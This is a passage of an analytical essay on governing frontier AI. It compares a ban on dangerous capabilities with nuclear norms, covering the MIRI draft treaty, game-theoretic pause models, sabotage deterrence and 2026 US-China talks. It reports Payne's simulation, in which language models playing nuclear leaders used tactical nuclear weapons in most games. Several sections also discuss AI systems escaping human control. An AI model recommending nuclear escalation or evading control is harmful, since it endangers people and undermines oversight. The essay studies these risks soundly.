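People can also rely too heavily on a system that gives advice. Military and intelligence agencies are exploring language models for analysis and planning. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how three language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

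In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to an all-out nuclear attack. The models received only descriptions of the actions, without numbers showing which were more extreme. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and it told only the side whose action it had replaced.

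Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo was "no impediment" to escalation. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but New Scientist reported that at least one side used a smaller nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way.

Payne's models were trained on a great deal of writing about the horror of nuclear war and could presumably have explained the taboo if asked, but they did not follow it. The American players in Pauly's Cold War games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but the two sets of games were different, so the results can't be compared directly.

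Payne's design also encouraged aggression in some ways. Every match between rivals ended with a winner, 86 per cent of them by a knockout, and a player trying to win has less reason to compromise than a president trying to ensure a country's survival. Claude won all its matches against rivals in games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. Because the results depended so heavily on the scenario, we can't infer from 21 games how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. AI companies have also released newer models since, which might behave differently.

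The models also played leaders, and nobody tested how a human leader would respond to their advice. A president who finds nuclear use unthinkable could reject advice to consider it. The risk is greater with someone like Eisenhower or Nixon, who held back because other people objected. Johnson's advisers helped keep nuclear use out of the options under discussion, but a system that lists a small nuclear strike beside a blockade and a bombing raid would make it an option again.

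The promise that Biden and Xi made would not prevent this, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The first version of the American political declaration included a broader commitment for governments to keep people in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision about nuclear use, which would have covered at least some of the advice a leader receives. The United States removed that commitment when it revised the declaration in November 2023. The Seoul blueprint included the idea again, but China did not endorse it.

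## Frontier AI: whose acceptance a ban on dangerous capabilities would need

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. Some researchers and campaigners want a norm against dangerous AI capabilities, those that could cause mass harm or let a system escape human control. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Experts disagree about how soon anyone could build it. American and Chinese companies are the closest, and both governments want their country to lead.

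### What the rule would forbid

Governments could make separate rules for acquiring and for using nuclear weapons because a warhead can sit in storage for decades. With AI, building, holding and using are much harder to separate. A company builds a system by training it, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. The company then holds the weights as a file, which a thief can copy. Because a model earns nothing unless someone runs it, the company usually puts it to work at once, often on the company's own research.

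A rule against use, like the nuclear taboo, could cover a government that ordered an AI system to shut down another country's power grid. It would not cover a system that escaped control during a test, because no leader would have decided to attack anyone. A ban on possessing dangerous systems would come too late to prevent that accident, and inspectors could never be sure that every copy had been deleted. The strictest proposals therefore try to stop anyone from building such systems.

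Before a system is trained, nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do. A ban has to apply to something measurable, such as the amount of computing used in training, so it will cover some harmless systems and may miss some dangerous ones.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, contains a full draft of such a ban. They think superintelligence built with today's methods could well kill everyone. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic a computer performs.

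| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only approved methods, and only after American and Chinese inspectors on site agree |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit is below what companies had already used. People could keep using existing models but could not train them much further.

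The draft would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to move to a declared site open to inspectors. Even the largest group that could legally remain unmonitored, running at full speed, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

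Better methods would undermine these limits, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes more than 200 times as much. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, and it offers asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. They concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to find. Such a team would need much less cover than the tens of thousands of weapons workers the Soviet Union hid behind a drug industry.

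An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and all members would have to agree to any action, including a surprise inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, which no single country can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI researchers rely instead on the two countries' intelligence services, which would receive everything the inspectors collected.

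A country that broke the rules would first face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Members could also take these "Protective Actions" against countries that never signed. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

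The draft cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. But Iran was much weaker than its attackers, and an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat of force might make smaller countries comply, but it is a poor substitute for American and Chinese acceptance of a ban.

The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, are both critical states, since the ban would fail without either. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, that might gain a couple of years. Taiwan matters too, because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to its signing as a state. The draft suggests that Taiwan follow the rules without joining, as it already does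 with the NPT.

The MIRI researchers admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. Nuclear history gives limited support to this expectation, since American and Soviet leaders understood what a nuclear war would do and kept building warheads. But a warhead mainly threatens the enemy, whereas a superintelligence that escapes control also threatens the country that built it, so a government might stop out of self-interest.

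### When a pause would pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a selfish government would do so. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

In the model, two states each decide whether to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W runs from 0, if winning first brings no advantage, to 1, if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C. A winner that paused always keeps control, while one that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing it. This figure is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Among more than 2,700 surveyed, between 38 and 51 per cent gave a disaster on that scale at least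 a 10 per cent chance.

Racing also makes a state faster. How much this helps depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the two states are level and σ is low (0.1), racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. With W at 1, the formulas in the paper then give these average payoffs:

| Choices | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
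|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing no matter what its rival does, although both would gain if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a pause usually have in mind. When C is 3, each state does best by copying the other, so a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. When C is 10, a state should pause even if its rival races, because racing only adds to the danger.

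The exact boundaries come from two conditions. Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), let B be (1 − s)/σ, and let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and prefers to pause despite a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

For two evenly matched states, these boundaries are about 1.6 and 8.9. They fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the winner's advantage is smaller (W = 0.7). If σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the contest.

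The result changes when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C passed about 1.4, the leader would pause whatever its rival did, but the weaker state would keep racing until C reached about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the weaker state races and gains a better chance of winning, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

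Most people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If leaders agreed and also believed the 15 per cent risk estimate, the model implies that both countries should have paused already. They have not, so their leaders probably doubt the estimate. If leaders put the risk at 1 per cent but still think that racing brings the same gain in speed, the boundaries for level states rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 38 and 171. The paper's formula for B does not cover this case because it makes the gain in speed shrink along with the risk.

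The model's pause is also milder than the MIRI ban. One state still wins safely in the end, and the stronger state is more likely to win. No state cheats in secret in the model, and the paper treats verification as a separate problem. A government that would accept a short delay on those terms might reject a ban that could last for decades.

The paper cites three events from 2023 as evidence that leaders are taking the danger more seriously: the open letter calling for a six-month pause, President Biden's executive order on AI in October, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in November. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so official concern has not grown steadily.

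Despite these faults, the model helps show what a norm could do. When C lies between the two boundaries, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A shared expectation that responsible countries do not race could lead both to hold back, without changing either state's interests. But a breakthrough that gave one side a clear lead or made the danger look smaller could end the pause, unless leaders also thought the rule was right.

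### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals would keep a voluntary pause. Armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, such as hacking, and without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of secret work. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

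"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that fear will restrain governments instead. If one country seemed about to build a superintelligence, its rivals would fear for their survival whether or not it kept control of the system, and they would try to sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals could start by spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at it. Large data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

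The threat of sabotage would work even against a leader who thought superintelligence legitimate, which is its main advantage over a norm. But the attacker has to know when a rival's project has become dangerous, which is hard to tell because AI improves in many small steps and the same data center may train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so their proposal also requires some of the openness that a treaty would.

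Secrecy causes another difficulty. According to the paper, training often goes wrong by itself, so a hidden attack can be mistaken for an accident. That protects the attacker, but a government that thinks it had an accident will try again, because it doesn't know it crossed a line.

The paper also proposes that rivals agree on which acts would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and leave them unfortified. It compares this to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A government would then have to treat an attack on its most valuable computers as a predictable response rather than the start of a war. That is also a norm, though one about sabotage rather than superintelligence, and nothing suggests that Washington or Beijing accepts it.

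A threat of sabotage can stop a single defector if its project is large and visible, but it would do little against a project that needed few chips. It also does not make anyone want the capability less. Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme have delayed it for years but also given Iranian leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb.

### Keeping the technology in a few hands

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, ask for less from the leading countries. Their "NPT+" would let a few powers develop advanced AI and stop it from spreading to others. Those powers would agree on how to use it and compensate everyone else, for instance with online access to the systems but not to their weights.

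Such an arrangement is easier to start because it needs fewer countries to agree. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips without China's agreement, and 42 governments coordinate controls on arms exports through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not a treaty. Strong countries like rules that preserve their lead. They also have less to fear from cheating, since a tenth nuclear power changes the balance much less than the first one did. And officials can track goods crossing a border more easily than they can monitor work inside a laboratory.

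The paper predicts three problems. Excluded countries will resent the rule, and companies will want to sell to them. The strong countries may overlook violations by their friends, as happened when nuclear exporters made an exception for India. Apart from the chips it runs on, AI is also harder to track than uranium.

The scheme's main weakness, for anyone worried about superintelligence, is that the United States and China could still build it. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that their scheme would be enough only if the temptation to take risks faded as AI improved. This happened to some extent with nuclear weapons. Once each superpower was sure it could strike back, an extra warhead added little, and they could agree on limits. If every advance in AI keeps bringing a large gain, a race between two countries could end as badly as a race between ten.

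They also find no clear example of great powers limiting the development of a powerful weapon that had no ready substitute. The bans on gas, germs and blinding lasers fit this finding, since the great powers had other weapons to use instead. Nothing could replace superintelligence if it turned out to be as powerful as its builders hope.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors therefore also consider having one international body develop the most advanced AI for everyone. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. The two leading countries would have to trust such a body more than they have trusted any other.

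### Objections to the nuclear comparison

All these proposals borrow from nuclear history. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that they should not, for three reasons. AI is useful in almost every trade, while nuclear technology has few important uses besides weapons and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can withhold, but AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them into China in large numbers despite American controls. Finally, one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes useful gradually.

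AI's many uses need not rule out a ban, since the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals that also have peaceful uses according to their intended purpose. That approach doesn't carry over easily to AI, because a very capable system that a company trains for entirely peaceful reasons could still escape control. The MIRI draft therefore limits the size of the training run, whatever the builder's intentions.

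The point about ingredients is more damaging. Export controls usually only delay a country's progress, and Chinese companies may eventually make equally good chips. The MIRI proposal doesn't depend on withholding chips from China, because China would help to run it. But it does depend on large training runs still needing thousands of chips, and the proposal acknowledges that it would be weaker if that changed.

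The commentary concedes that superintelligence might have the same all-or-nothing effect as a bomb, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. It recommends bodies like the one that sets safety standards for international aviation. Such bodies work well when a country that ignores a standard mainly hurts itself, or when others can shut it out. For example, an airline that skips inspections can lose its landing rights. But a superintelligent system that escaped from one country's laboratory could harm people everywhere, and shutting that country out afterwards would not help them. The choice between aviation and the NPT as a model therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence is a real prospect.

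### Status and profit

Leading in AI brings a state prestige, much as a nuclear test did in the 1960s, whereas chemical weapons bring disgrace. In 2017 China's government announced that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and American presidents of both parties have promised to keep the United States in the lead. P in the earlier numerical illustration is therefore positive.

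A norm might still stigmatize superintelligence while leaving the rest of AI respectable, as people despise nerve gas but admire the chemical industry. That distinction will be harder to draw for AI, because the model a company is proudest of can also be the most dangerous thing it has made.

The proposals would affect prestige in different ways. NPT+ would create another club of privileged powers, and Sagan's account of the 1960s suggests that other countries would want to join it. A threat of sabotage does not reduce prestige, and even adds to it if people take an attack as proof that a project was important. The MIRI draft would give the United States and China permanent authority over everyone else's AI, and so high status without superintelligence. Other countries might call that a new kind of apartheid, as India said of the NPT.

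AI companies sell to everyone, unlike the makers of gas shells, whose only customers were armies. In 2025 the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in working towards superintelligence. Any government that stopped such plans would have to answer to investors, employees and customers. Fear of losing trade helped win American chemical companies over to the ban on chemical weapons, and the MIRI draft offers a similar incentive, since only members could own large numbers of AI chips. But AI companies make their living from ever more capable models, and chemical companies did not depend on nerve gas in that way.

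AI companies and their scientists might restrain themselves, as some scientists in other fields have. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague not to publish an idea for a plutonium bomb. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules for altering genes. They had temporarily paused some experiments before the meeting. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the scientists themselves were the most eager to end the pause, and think professional disapproval works only while neither profits nor national security is at stake.

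After thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon drone project, the company let the contract lapse and promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Companies can still make a ban much easier to enforce, because they know where the chips are and what their staff are working on, but they cannot sustain one if their own government wants them to race.

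### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Chinese and American officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations that month, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

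The name of the US-China "super intelligence" dialogue suggests more than the talks offer. Trump's administration says "super intelligence" where most people say AI, and Trump and Xi agreed to use the term, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). But China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Campaigners want people to hear "superintelligence" as a warning, but the American government now uses it for an industry it intends to lead.

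Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the agenda on 10 November, a week before the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says that the countries expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also says that their interests will not always coincide. None of this forbids a capability, but it could help bring about a limit, since inspectors would need agreed tests, and a government that hears about a rival's accidents may take its own risks more seriously.

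Trump has spoken against slowing AI down. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he promised never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

On 29 September Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It may make accidents less likely, but it does not restrict what the companies build, and it does not bind China.

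China's position is less clear. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and Chinese officials often speak of keeping the technology under human control. Such an organisation would give China more influence over the rules, and China can support it without requiring any company to stop anything. The government has not proposed a limit on training, and companies such as Alibaba say they are working towards superintelligence. Chinese leaders may also see a pause as a way to preserve an American lead. They would show more clearly that they accept a ban by offering a limit on their own companies that inspectors could check.

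Both governments talk about shared risks, but neither has given up anything to reduce them. They have not even formally consented to a rule against dangerous capabilities, so no one can yet test whether they would comply with one.

### Who is asking for a slower pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The American Enterprise Institute, a research group in Washington, objected that a ban would give "an enormous advantage to China".

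In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute is not neutral, and the question made agreement easy because it mentioned no rivals or drawbacks. A poll that described China as a few months behind might well find less support for stopping, just as surveys found that military arguments weakened Americans' aversion to nuclear weapons.

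Some company leaders have called for restraint too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators even if other companies did not. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

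These executives have a commercial reason to want a common pace, because rules that bind everyone protect the companies in front. But they also invite outsiders to look for faults in their products, which is a real disadvantage to them. Admitting evaluators is the only step Amodei and Altman promised to take on their own. Whether they slow down depends on what their competitors do, as Roussel and his co-authors' model would predict for companies that prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to stop.

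Employees take a greater personal risk when they speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone, and in October people who had recently left AI companies testified to New York's city council. They resemble the scientists who warned about fallout in the 1950s, and an AI treaty would need people like them to act as whistleblowers.

A popular movement could make an American president accept limits on AI without being convinced of them, as happened to Eisenhower and Nixon with nuclear weapons. It would have much less influence over Xi, who faces no competitive election and whose government can silence a campaign. American voters might then ask why their country should stop alone. The nuclear taboo was able to grow even though the pressure was similarly uneven, because the United States lost little by not using its bombs as long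 as it kept them as a deterrent. A country that stopped developing AI would have no comparable deterrent if its rival continued.
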